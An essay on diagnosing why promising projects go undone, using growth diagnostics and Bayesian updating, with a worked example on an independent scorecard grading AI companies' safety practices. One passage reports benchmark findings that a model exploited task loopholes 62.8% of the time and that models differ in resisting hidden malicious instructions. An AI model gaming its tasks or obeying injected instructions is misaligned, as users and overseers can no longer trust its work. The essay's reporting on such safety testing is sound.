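In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco advised governments to look for the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would do most for economic growth. They thought governments were spending limited political capital on long lists of reforms, many of which targeted things that weren't holding the economy back.

Their method is a decision tree. An economist first asks whether firms invest little because investments pay badly, because investors can't keep what they earn, or because borrowing costs too much. Each answer leads to narrower questions. If investors can't keep their earnings, for example, the cause may be high taxes or weak property rights. At each step the economist asks what they would expect to see if that were the real problem.

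In the 1990s Brazil and El Salvador both saved little, and their workers had few years of schooling by Latin American standards. But only Brazil showed signs that a shortage of savings was holding back investment. Such a shortage should make borrowing expensive, and in 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was more than 30% after inflation and its foreign debt was 460% of its exports. El Salvador had a good credit rating and the lowest lending rates in the region, and its banks had so much spare cash that they lent to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment didn't rise.

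Schooling showed the same contrast. The pay increase from an extra year of school was among the largest in Latin America in Brazil's case, but below the regional average in El Salvador's. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that El Salvador had too few worthwhile investments, and that more education alone would mainly have lowered educated workers' pay.

A project with no founder may be in El Salvador's position. The gap is easy to see, but that doesn't show that a founder is what the project needs most.

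### Signs of a real shortage

Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, describe four signs that a shortage is really holding an economy back. All four can be adapted to project ideas:

- The scarce thing has a high price. If money is scarce, founders will accept poor terms or work unpaid. If founders are scarce, funders will offer good salaries and referral fees, as Coefficient Giving does.
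- When there is more of it, activity increases. AI safety has far more money now than in 2023, so a project that lacked only money then should probably have started by now.
- People try to get round the shortage. Rethink Priorities, for example, turned to running projects itself instead of finding outside founders.
- Activities that need little of it do better than activities that need a lot, much as camels do better than hippos in a desert. If companies' consent is the obstacle, projects that need it should go undone while similar projects that don't need it go ahead.

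No single sign is enough to identify the right explanation. Graduate unemployment, for example, could mean that employers don't want more graduates or that colleges are teaching badly. Santos and Hani therefore look at pay as well. If graduates earn far more than other workers and few are unemployed, the country probably has too few of them. If many are unemployed despite the high pay, the problem may be the quality of their education, or skilled people may be in the wrong jobs. Similarly, a funder who offers good pay and attracts no applicants has a different problem from one who offers the same pay and rejects a hundred weak applicants.

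Removing one obstacle can also make things worse if another problem remains. Hausmann and colleagues give the example of a country that limits foreign borrowing. Lifting the limit would normally help, but if households already care too little about the future, they may borrow so much that the country ends up poorer. Similarly, a shortage of founders could be preventing a harmful project from starting.

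Once one constraint is removed, another may limit progress. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues thought its weak institutions had become a more serious obstacle as the economy grew. Perhaps for this reason, *Diagnostics for industrialisation* (2022), a review of such methods, recommends combining growth diagnostics with broader and more forward-looking ones. Before recruiting a founder for the router software, a funder should find out whether any AI company would install it.

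Diagnosis is most useful when one step is much worse than the others. Suppose a project has to get through four steps, three with an 80% chance of success and one with a 5% chance. Its overall chance is under 3%, and raising the weak step to 80% would increase that to 41%. If all four steps stood at 50%, there would be no binding constraint, and raising any one of them to 100% would only increase the overall chance from 6% to 12%.

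### What each explanation would make visible

The table applies the same reasoning to project ideas.

| Explanation | What one would observe if it were true | Cheapest test | Response if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated estimate | People lose interest as they learn the details; earlier attempts achieved little; a second scorer gives a much lower score | Search for failed attempts and get a blind second score | Lower the estimate, move the idea down the list and record why |
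| Risk of harm | Well-informed people decline, are vague in public and give specific reasons in private | Pay someone with no stake to write the case for harm | Redesign the project or drop it, and warn others who might try it |
| No founder | People praise the idea and money is on offer, but those who could lead it have other commitments | Ask people who declined what would have changed their minds | Improve the terms, recruit directly or approach an existing organisation |
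| No funding or nobody to assess it | Complete proposals exist, with leaders ready to start, and funders rejected them for reasons unrelated to merit or never read them | Ask funders and applicants for rejected proposals | Find another funder or pay for an assessment |
| Failed coordination | Several people would act if nobody else did, or wrongly believe that somebody is acting, or need one another's consent | Ask each person who they think is doing the work | Ask one person by name, let old claims lapse or arrange conditional pledges |

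Harvard's Growth Lab, which uses growth diagnostics in its field projects, then asks why nobody has removed the constraint. The answer can change what a funder should do. If suitable founders are declining because of pay, the funder can offer more, but if it's because they already do something more valuable, it would be better to leave them where they are.

Project ideas are harder to diagnose than economies, because no market sets a price for founders and there may be only a few people to ask. Even for economies, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) offers a way of thinking about the problem rather than a step-by-step manual.

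### Six tests, cheapest first

The first test is a search for existing and failed work, which might take two days. The search should cover several names for the same idea, projects inside larger organisations, and attempts that ended without an announcement. If it finds a competent team already doing the work, no further diagnosis is needed. Finding nothing is only weak evidence of a gap, because Snodin's team once searched fairly thoroughly and still did not notice that a field was crowded.

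The next test is to interview, in private, people who considered the idea and decided against it. Arranging and holding five or six interviews might take a week. The person who listed the idea can usually name one or two people to talk to, funders may know others, and each interviewee can suggest more. Interviews are probably the most useful of the six tests for the time they take, because an answer can point to any of the five explanations.

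Interviewees may give a polite reason, such as "I didn't have time", instead of the real one. The interviewer can then ask whether they would start next month if somebody guaranteed them two years' salary. Those who say yes probably did lack time or money, while those who hesitate usually have another reason and may give it if the conversation is confidential.

The third test is to have an outsider write the case that the project would do harm, which would take two or three days. The writer shouldn't be the idea's author, a possible founder or a rival for the same money, and should get the same fee whatever they conclude. Anyone paid to look for dangers will find some, so the useful questions are how large the damage could be and whether anyone could undo it. It also helps to have the same writer examine a project already under way, for comparison.

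Although interviews may yield more information for the money, this test has to come before any public search or call, because publicity makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

A time-limited founder search takes much more work and could use three months of a recruiter's time. Its result also depends heavily on the terms, which made Rethink Priorities' 2023 search hard to interpret. Snodin later told a reader that there were probably many great projects for a well-suited founding team with enough support, but that "well-suited" might be a high bar. Whoever runs the search should therefore decide in advance how many people to approach, what to offer them and what would count as failure.

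A funded call for proposals reaches people the funder has never met, but it takes months of work and requires money set aside for the winners. It is good at distinguishing a shortage of money from a shortage of founders. It is worse at showing whether the idea is sound, since able people may apply because they share the funder's inflated estimate.

A funder's decisions can also distort the results of the test. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than it had planned. The number of grants would therefore reflect this change of plan as well as the quality of the applicants. Filters can distort the results too. Project Tailwind, for instance, automatically removes submissions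 that its software identifies as AI-generated, and Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission.

The last test is a small, reversible pilot. It needs a founder and money, so it comes after the others, but it is the only one that shows directly whether the project works. For the router software, a team could protect a dummy model at one company for three months while hired attackers try to steal it. The team should agree beforehand on what result would make it stop, because otherwise it could blame any failure on a lack of time.

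### A call that draws no strong applicant

Suppose a funder skips the interviews and runs a call first, perhaps because its staff already know how to run one. If no strong applicant comes forward, how much has the funder learned?

For simplicity, assume that exactly one of the five explanations is the main reason the project is undone. Before the call, the funder gives each explanation a prior probability and estimates the probability that the call would draw no strong applicant if that explanation were true (the likelihood). If none applies, the funder multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides the result by the sum of the five products to get the posterior. All the numbers are illustrative.

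| Explanation | Prior | Chance of no strong applicant | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated estimate | 40% | 0.6 | 0.240 | 38% |
| Risk of harm | 15% | 0.7 | 0.105 | 17% |
| No founder | 20% | 0.9 | 0.180 | 28% |
| No funding | 10% | 0.2 | 0.020 | 3% |
| Failed coordination | 15% | 0.6 | 0.090 | 14% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.635 | 100% |

The call has nearly ruled out a lack of funding. If money had been the only obstacle, the chance that nobody would come forward was only 0.2. Under the other four explanations, that chance was between 0.6 and 0.9, so the call barely separates them. A shortage of founders now looks somewhat more likely, but an inflated estimate is still the leading explanation.

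A strong application would have been weak evidence that the idea was good. The likelihoods would then have been 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4. The probability of the funding explanation would have risen from 10% to 22%, but the probability that the estimate was inflated would have risen too, from 40% to 44%. A funder who took the application as proof of a good idea would therefore have been wrong nearly half the time.

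The next step is to interview people who considered the idea and declined. Suppose most of them say the project is worth doing but they couldn't leave their jobs. The funder estimates the probability of this result at 0.6 if the main problem was a shortage of founders, 0.2 if it was funding or coordination, and 0.1 if the estimate was inflated or the project was dangerous. Updating the posteriors in the table with these likelihoods raises the probability of a founder shortage from 28% to 66%. The probability of an inflated estimate falls to 15%, and that of a dangerous project falls to 6%.

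The likelihoods are guesses, so the exact posteriors aren't very reliable. But writing down the likelihoods before a test shows whether the test is worth running. If a funder can't think of a result that would be much more likely under one explanation than another, the test won't help the funder tell which explanation is right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The 66% is probably too high. The people who told the interviewer they couldn't leave their jobs may be the same people who didn't answer the call. If so, the call added little to what the interviews had shown. The interviews alone would have raised the probability of a founder shortage from 20% to 53%. The right figure is between 53% and 66%, depending on how many other suitable people saw the call.

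Repeating the call next year for the same audience would make this problem worse. A careless funder would apply the likelihoods a second time, and a founder shortage would overtake an inflated estimate as the likelier explanation, by 37% to 33%, even if nothing had changed and nobody new had seen the call.

A funder can also easily count inaction twice. The five priors already assume that the project is undone, so the funder shouldn't lower the estimate again because nobody has acted. An assessor who has reduced a score because the idea came top of a long list should also give a lower prior to the explanation that the estimate is inflated, since the reduction removed part of the inflation.

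If six specialists all heard the same warning from one respected researcher, their concerns count as one objection, so the interviewer should ask everyone how they reached their view.

### How Ambitious Impact chooses charities

Ambitious Impact (AIM), an incubator formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, has a more developed process than either of the AI safety teams that tried to launch projects from lists. It mostly works on global health and animal welfare. Its founders published a general explanation of why good ideas go undone before the programme began. In *Why charity entrepreneurship?*, Greig, Savoie and Savoie (2015) argued that people mostly start charities because an idea excites them, that few search the research literature first, and that many donors don't seem to care what their donations achieve. They inferred that if one person didn't start an effective charity to fill a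 gap, it would probably be a long time before anyone else did.

They had some evidence for this, because GiveWell had published a list of priority programmes for which it couldn't find a promising charity. But their explanation is too general to help anyone choose between the ideas on a list.

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* describes how the organisation makes that choice. The researchers limit the time they spend at each stage:

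| Stage | Hours | Ideas left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Collect ideas | about 50 | 150 to 400 |
| Two independent quick ratings of each idea | about 120 | about 50 |
| Check the evidence, the likely ways to fail and the cost-effectiveness | about 130 | about 15 |
| Interview experts and examine the case against each idea | about 150 | about 10 |
| Investigate the leading ideas in depth | 700 to 900 | 2 to 4 |

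Several of these steps would reveal why an idea has not been carried out. The independent ratings give some protection against inflated scores. Each researcher also scores the surviving ideas on factors that might make a new charity fail. Later, the team interviews at least one expert about each idea, identifies one to six crucial considerations or arguments against it, and spends an hour and a half on each consideration or argument.

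The researchers assess neglectedness in the last of these stages, after about 450 hours of work on the whole list. The published summary includes no step for finding people who considered an idea and declined it. An expert may mention such people, but an expert on malaria won't necessarily know why three possible founders of a malaria charity gave up.

Sometimes the organisation does give a reason for a gap. *Introducing our newest recommended ideas* proposes a charity to support local groups that monitor air pollution. It says that poor local data makes pollution less visible to researchers and policymakers, which contributes to its neglect. This explanation is specific enough to test. If it is right, countries with better monitoring should have more people working on the problem. But the page also says that global support for these groups has been limited, which describes the gap without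 explaining it. When a recommendation attributes a gap to the lack of something the new charity would supply, that explanation needs an independent check.

### Problems instead of solutions

AIM has mostly given founders a specific intervention to carry out. For a round of animal charities that starts in February 2027, it will mainly recommend problems instead, and will pay founders for three months after the training programme to talk to people in the industry and test possible solutions. Its reason is that well-evidenced, fully planned interventions that nobody is already pursuing are far rarer in animal welfare than in global health. AI safety is probably closer to animal welfare than to global health in this respect.

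AIM also says that easy opportunities remain across the whole field "because barely anyone is in the orchard". It says it used to launch only two to four animal charities a year because it lacked excellent founders and growing charities struggled to get funding. It says both problems are easing. It will now encourage people with higher living costs to ask for larger stipends, which is the right response if pay was keeping good founders away.

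The best example in its favour is the Shrimp Welfare Project. Aaron Boddy, who had not thought much about shrimp before, co-founded it through the incubator in 2021. The charity supplies electrical stunners to dozens of producers in nine countries and, by its own estimate, reduces the end-of-life suffering of 6.5 billion shrimp a year. An incubator naturally chooses its successes as examples, but the case still shows that a project can go undone because nobody has asked a capable person to consider it.

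The researchers are assessing more than 100 problems for the new round. Their criteria include the scale of the problem, the economics, the strength of the evidence, and whether they can already see several solutions worth testing. They also ask whether any opposition can be overcome, which should expose some failures of coordination. But the published criteria don't include why the work hasn't been done already. The three months of exploration would be a good time for founders to find out, since they will be meeting the people most likely to know.

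### Why neglectedness is a poor substitute

Many effective altruists score a problem higher if fewer people are working on it. Any of the five explanations can account for why few people are, so the score can't distinguish between them. For example, a dangerous project that ten careful people have declined gets the same high score as a safe one that nobody has noticed.

Neglect can raise the value an idea would have if it is sound, while lowering the chance that it is sound. Suppose a neglected idea would do $1 million of good if sound, but has only a 12% chance of being sound because ten capable people passed it by. Another idea, in a busier field, would add only $300,000 of good but has a 60% chance of being sound. The expected values are $120,000 and $180,000, so the idea in the busier field is the better choice. If interviews then show that the ten people passed the neglected idea by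 only because they were unavailable, and its chance of being sound rises to 50%, its expected value becomes $500,000.

Adding points for neglectedness also counts the same fact twice if the cost-effectiveness estimate already accounts for other people's work. Neglectedness is more useful as a reason to investigate an idea than as part of its final score.

### When to stop investigating

An investigation has gone far enough when no likely result of the next test would change what the funder does. For example, the sensible next step is to look for a founder whether the probability of a founder shortage is 53% or 66%, so further interviews about founders would be wasted.

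An explanation with a low probability can still be worth investigating, though. After the interviews in the example, harm had a probability of only 6%. But if the project could cause a $1 billion disaster and nobody has written the case for harm, that case is still worth two or three days' work.

Time limits help because there is always another person researchers could call. In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Prioritizing Ideas*, which describes an earlier version of the process, researchers ranked about 100 ideas and expected to study only about the top third in more depth in that round. This saves time, and the researchers did not completely rule out any of the ideas.

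A funder who stops considering a project should write down what would reopen the question, so that the next person to see the idea finds more than an old rejection. For deep audits of AI companies in early 2026, the note would have been "reopen if two leading companies agree to take part", which happened within the year.

### Would it be cheaper just to try?

Some founders will object that they could have built something in the time these interviews take. The objection is strongest for small projects. If the search, the interviews and the case for harm take 100 hours at $60 an hour, they cost $6,000, or 20% of a $30,000 pilot. Counting money alone, the tests pay for themselves if they prevent at least one failed pilot for every five ideas tested. For projects the size of the $3 million router software, preventing one failure for every 500 ideas tested would be enough.

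AIM's costs fall in between. Its 2023–24 process took roughly 1,200 to 1,400 hours, not counting background reading. At $60 an hour and three recommended ideas, that is about $26,000 per idea. Charity Entrepreneurship advertises seed grants of $150,000 to $190,000 for its new animal charities and expects about 95% of projects to receive one. The research would therefore add roughly 15% to the cost of a typical grant.

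Even a small project is worth checking for a day, since Rethink Priorities expected to rule out 40% of its leading ideas after about a day's work on each. Ten hours of checking would cost $600, or 2% of a $30,000 pilot.

But tests can also reject good ideas. If a $30,000 project would do $360,000 of good, wrongly abandoning it loses a net $330,000, as much as 11 failed pilots at $30,000 each. Anyone who demands strong evidence before every small attempt will probably lose more from missed successes than they save on failures.

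Running a pilot doesn't replace finding out why a project hasn't been done, because it's often unclear why a pilot failed. The idea may have been bad, the founder may have been unsuitable, or a company may have refused to cooperate. If the founder first spends a week talking to earlier candidates for the role, a failure is easier to interpret and the next team is less likely to repeat it.

For a cheap and reversible project, a founder should spend a day searching, talk to a few people who declined it, and start unless one of them raises a serious objection. A project that could do lasting harm needs the written case for harm even if it is cheap, because the damage from a mistake depends little on the size of the grant.

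## A worked example: an independent scorecard of AI companies

When Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers in May 2026, he listed "a high-credibility AI company scorecard project" among dozens of projects that needed a founder. Such a scorecard would grade AI companies on how well they guard against the dangers of their own models. Engineers could use it to choose an employer, and big customers, insurers and investors to decide which companies to deal with. Journalists and legislators could check a company's claims without reading its technical documents.

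Even an accurate scorecard will do good only if some of these people act on the grades and the companies care enough to change what they do.

### Who already grades the companies

The easiest way to check whether an idea is undone is to search for existing work, and in this case there is a lot. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute published the fourth edition in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its preparations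 to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The index comes out twice a year and appears to be continuing.

SaferAI, a research non-profit, grades only companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The ratings help readers see what a company has promised, but not whether it keeps its promises.

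Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. He listed steps that AI companies should take and scored seven companies on them. None scored above 5% for preparing to protect its model weights and code from the most capable attackers. In May 2025 he announced a rebuilt version of the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), but admitted, "I don't feel great about the numbers". When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, he answered that they conveyed real information and that he knew of no better substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean. In September 2025 he stopped maintaining the site, adding that he might return or hand it to someone else.

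An older scorecard from Stanford University measured openness. Fortune's *Major AI models flunk transparency test* (2023) reported an average of 37 out of 100 and a top score of 54. Stanford published another edition in May 2024.

More organisations have published ratings since Muehlhauser's post. In July, the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announced a public ranking of models' safeguards. The start-up Gray Swan later launched a tracker that tests models on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Both rate models, not the companies behind them. Critics of OpenAI published the *OpenAI Report Card* in October, but it covers only one company and mostly concerns the duties of its controlling non-profit.

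The closest match to Muehlhauser's description comes from Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit that two former OpenAI employees founded. According to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*, Guidelight graded five companies on six practices, including how they contain and monitor their models and how far they let outsiders review them. Its grades can be set beside those in the July index and in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December:

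| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Guidelight, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind (Google for Guidelight) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D+ |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- |

The two organisations agree about which companies are best but not about which is worst. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, while Guidelight found few concrete plans at either Meta or xAI. They measured different things, so both could be right, but a customer comparing their letter grades would not know that.

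Coefficient Giving describes Project Tailwind as a response to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Grading AI companies is not one of those problems, but there may be no scorecard that both a company's safety staff and its harshest critics would accept as fair.

The Future of Life Institute would struggle to persuade both. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that thinks a ban would be a mistake is unlikely to accept this as a neutral measure of safety. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

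The grades can also make small differences look important. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. If five experts each grade a company in all six areas, they give 30 marks, and lowering three of those marks by one step, such as from C+ to C, lowers the average by 0.03. A change of panel member could easily do that, and the panel gained a new member in 2026.

### Do grades change what companies do?

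A new scorecard is valuable only for what it adds to the existing ones, so anyone who rated the idea as if no others existed has overestimated it.

It is hard to tell whether scorecards do any good. IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* reported that in the institute's first index, in 2024, Anthropic got a C, Meta got an F and the other four companies got a D+ or lower. A year later OpenAI had a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without any grades, because companies were also publishing safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul, and European and American legislators were starting to require more disclosure.

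The improvement then stopped. Eight companies appear in both of the latest editions, and seven of them scored lower in July than in December. Their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, on a scale where a C is 2. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Future of Life Institute had added indicators for military work and for serious incidents.

The companies' broken promises are more telling. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. The institute had been grading all four since 2024. If they were very worried about bad grades, they should have kept these promises. They might have retreated further without the index, but nobody can observe that.

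The best evidence that the index has an effect concerns disclosure. The institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), reported that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. But the number was still five in 2026, out of nine companies instead of eight, and xAI did not respond. Answering a survey is also much easier for a company than delaying a product.

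Grades might influence companies more if investors backed them. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes a coalition of investors and campaigners that presses technology companies to disclose more about how they handle the ethics of AI. The coalition has gained dozens of members since 2022, which shows that investors are interested but not that companies have changed.

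On balance, the case that the idea is overestimated is strong on duplication but fairly weak on the effect of grades. Comparing graded and ungraded practices would help measure that effect. For example, the institute began grading military work in 2026, so if companies now publish rules on military work faster than rules on similar subjects that nobody grades, the index is probably having an effect. A single documented case of a company delaying a model to protect its grade would be even stronger evidence.

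### Rewarding paperwork

A scorecard could do harm by drawing effort towards whatever it measures. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it may undervalue a company's safety culture. It also has difficulty telling a secretive company from a careless one. A company with $1 million to spare might improve its grade by paying people to write a longer safety framework, but not by hiring security engineers.

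Candour can lower a company's grade too. The index counts publicly reported incidents, so a company that discloses an embarrassing failure may score lower than one that hides the same failure, although the graders also consider how the company responded.

A single letter grade also hides a lot. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes instead of properly completing its task 62.8% of the time in Gray Swan's tests, among the worse results, iAfrica reported. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing, and attackers succeeded only 2.3% of the time. A buyer might care about only one of these results, and an average would hide both.

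People may also read a relatively good grade as an endorsement. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), an article about Anthropic's military work, called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world because of its C+. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWEEK, 2026) pointed out that the scores don't certify how safely a model will perform in use. Someone who misses that warning might skip checks they would otherwise have made.

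These dangers are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that existing scorecards have caused such harm. They also don't explain the gap very well, since several organisations published grades anyway. A founder could reduce the danger by marking missing information as unknown instead of bad, and by changing some of the tests each year. This assessment would change if a company turned out to have moved staff from ungraded safety work to graded work, or if people who had considered running a scorecard said privately that they declined for fear of doing harm. Stein-Perlman would be a good person to ask, because he doubted his own numbers and later stopped, though his doubts may not be why he stopped.

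### Someone both sides would trust

Some people are willing to grade AI companies, including Guidelight's founders, Steven Adler and Page Hedley. Both worked at OpenAI, Adler as a safety researcher and Hedley as an adviser on policy and ethics, so they have the advantage of knowing what a company can hide from outsiders. But OpenAI may see them as disgruntled former employees, and its competitors may suspect favoritism because OpenAI shared Guidelight's top grade.

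Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes its tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. He is also a director of the OpenAI Foundation, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, and an OpenAI model came first in the tracker's test for exploiting loopholes. Nothing suggests that his position affected the result, and Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but critics of OpenAI would still bring up his position immediately. People who know enough to grade the companies have often worked for or advised one of them.

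Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI employee, might be acceptable to both sides, but he is busy running AVERI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that AVERI is also helping set standards for audits. Whoever runs a scorecard could use those standards without recruiting him.

AI Lab Watch is the best evidence for a shortage of founders. It had a working website, a scoring method and some readers, and its owner, Stein-Perlman, had said he might hand it over. Ten months later, the Future of Life Institute still listed the site's last update as September 2025. But Stein-Perlman had only mentioned the possibility, so suitable people may not have realised they could ask to take over.

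The founder may not need to be someone everyone trusts. Companies and critics could each nominate half of a grading panel and reject a few of the other side's nominees, while the founder organises the work. Someone could test whether this is realistic by asking ten company employees and ten critics to name graders they would accept. If the two lists had no names in common, a lack of trusted people would become the leading explanation for why the project hasn't been done.

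### Whose money?

Lack of money is the least likely explanation, because Coefficient Giving asked for the project and has plenty of money. Funding may have been a bigger obstacle in the past, since Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch without any. Lack of money would be a more likely explanation if a trusted team had submitted a complete proposal and several funders had turned it down.

It is harder to find funding that both sides consider free of conflicts of interest. A company that ranked last would bring up Coefficient Giving's 2017 grant to OpenAI and Holden Karnofsky's family tie to Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, though neither would make its grade wrong. Donors who hold shares in AI companies would have an even more obvious conflict.

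A scorecard could take no more than a quarter of its budget from any one funder and collect five years' money in advance, so that no funder could withdraw support after an unwelcome grade. Insurers and large customers could also buy subscriptions, which would show whether they found the grades useful. A financial or working tie doesn't always produce lenient grades. Gray Swan developed some of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, yet iAfrica reported that an Nvidia model did worst in Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden instructions.

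### What the companies would have to disclose

Several groups have made scorecards, so this case doesn't fit a volunteer's dilemma, in which each possible founder waits for another to act. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and it used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. Sharing work saves effort, but it also makes agreement between the scorecards weaker confirmation than it appears.

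Getting the companies' consent is a more serious obstacle. Anyone can grade a company from public documents without its permission, as the institute did with Mistral. But the institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. A scorecard that deserved much more trust would need to check those reports against internal records, which only the companies can share.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, which users can download and modify. A company that rejects the criteria has little reason to supply the evidence, so a new scorecard might have to negotiate its criteria before asking for records.

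Some of this is already changing without a scorecard. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, and Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly builds companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements. OpenAI's November agreements also give four outside assessors some access to its internal resources. The assessors' published findings could give a scorecard better evidence about OpenAI, but not about a competitor that gives outside assessors no access.

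The institute admits that graders lack verified information, which is strong evidence that they do. The evidence that companies would refuse a neutral grader is much weaker, because it comes from how they treated an organisation that campaigns on AI. Most of this obstacle would be removed if three or four leading companies offered in writing to open the same records to one grader.

### A provisional ranking

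The answer depends on which scorecard a funder has in mind. Another one based on public documents is probably worth much less than it appears, because others already do the work. One based on verified internal records could be worth a lot more, but it needs the companies' consent. As rough guesses about the main reason nobody runs the scorecard that Muehlhauser described, the explanations rank as follows:

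1. An inflated estimate: 40%
2. Failed coordination, mainly over companies' consent: 30%
3. No founder whom both sides would trust: 20%
4. Risk of harm: 5%
5. No funding or nobody to assess the proposal: 5%

A prospective founder should first ask Coefficient Giving whether it still sees a gap now that Guidelight has published its grades, and what a new scorecard would have to do differently. If Coefficient Giving is already paying someone to fill the gap, the founder can stop investigating.

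Otherwise, the next test is to interview 15 people who are supposed to use a scorecard: five insurers or corporate buyers, five engineers who recently changed jobs, and five people who work on safety policy at AI companies. The interviewer would ask each person to name a decision in the past year that a published grade had affected, then show them a mock scorecard based on verified records and ask which contract, job offer or release it would have changed. The questions should be about particular decisions because almost everyone will say that an independent scorecard sounds useful.

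Suppose the founder decides in advance that fewer than three people naming a decision counts as a bad result. The chance of that result might be 80% if the estimate is inflated and 30% under the other explanations. A bad result would raise the probability of an inflated estimate from 40% to 64%, and the founder should probably look for another project. A better result would lower it to 16%, and the founder should ask the nine companies which records they would show a grader in confidence.
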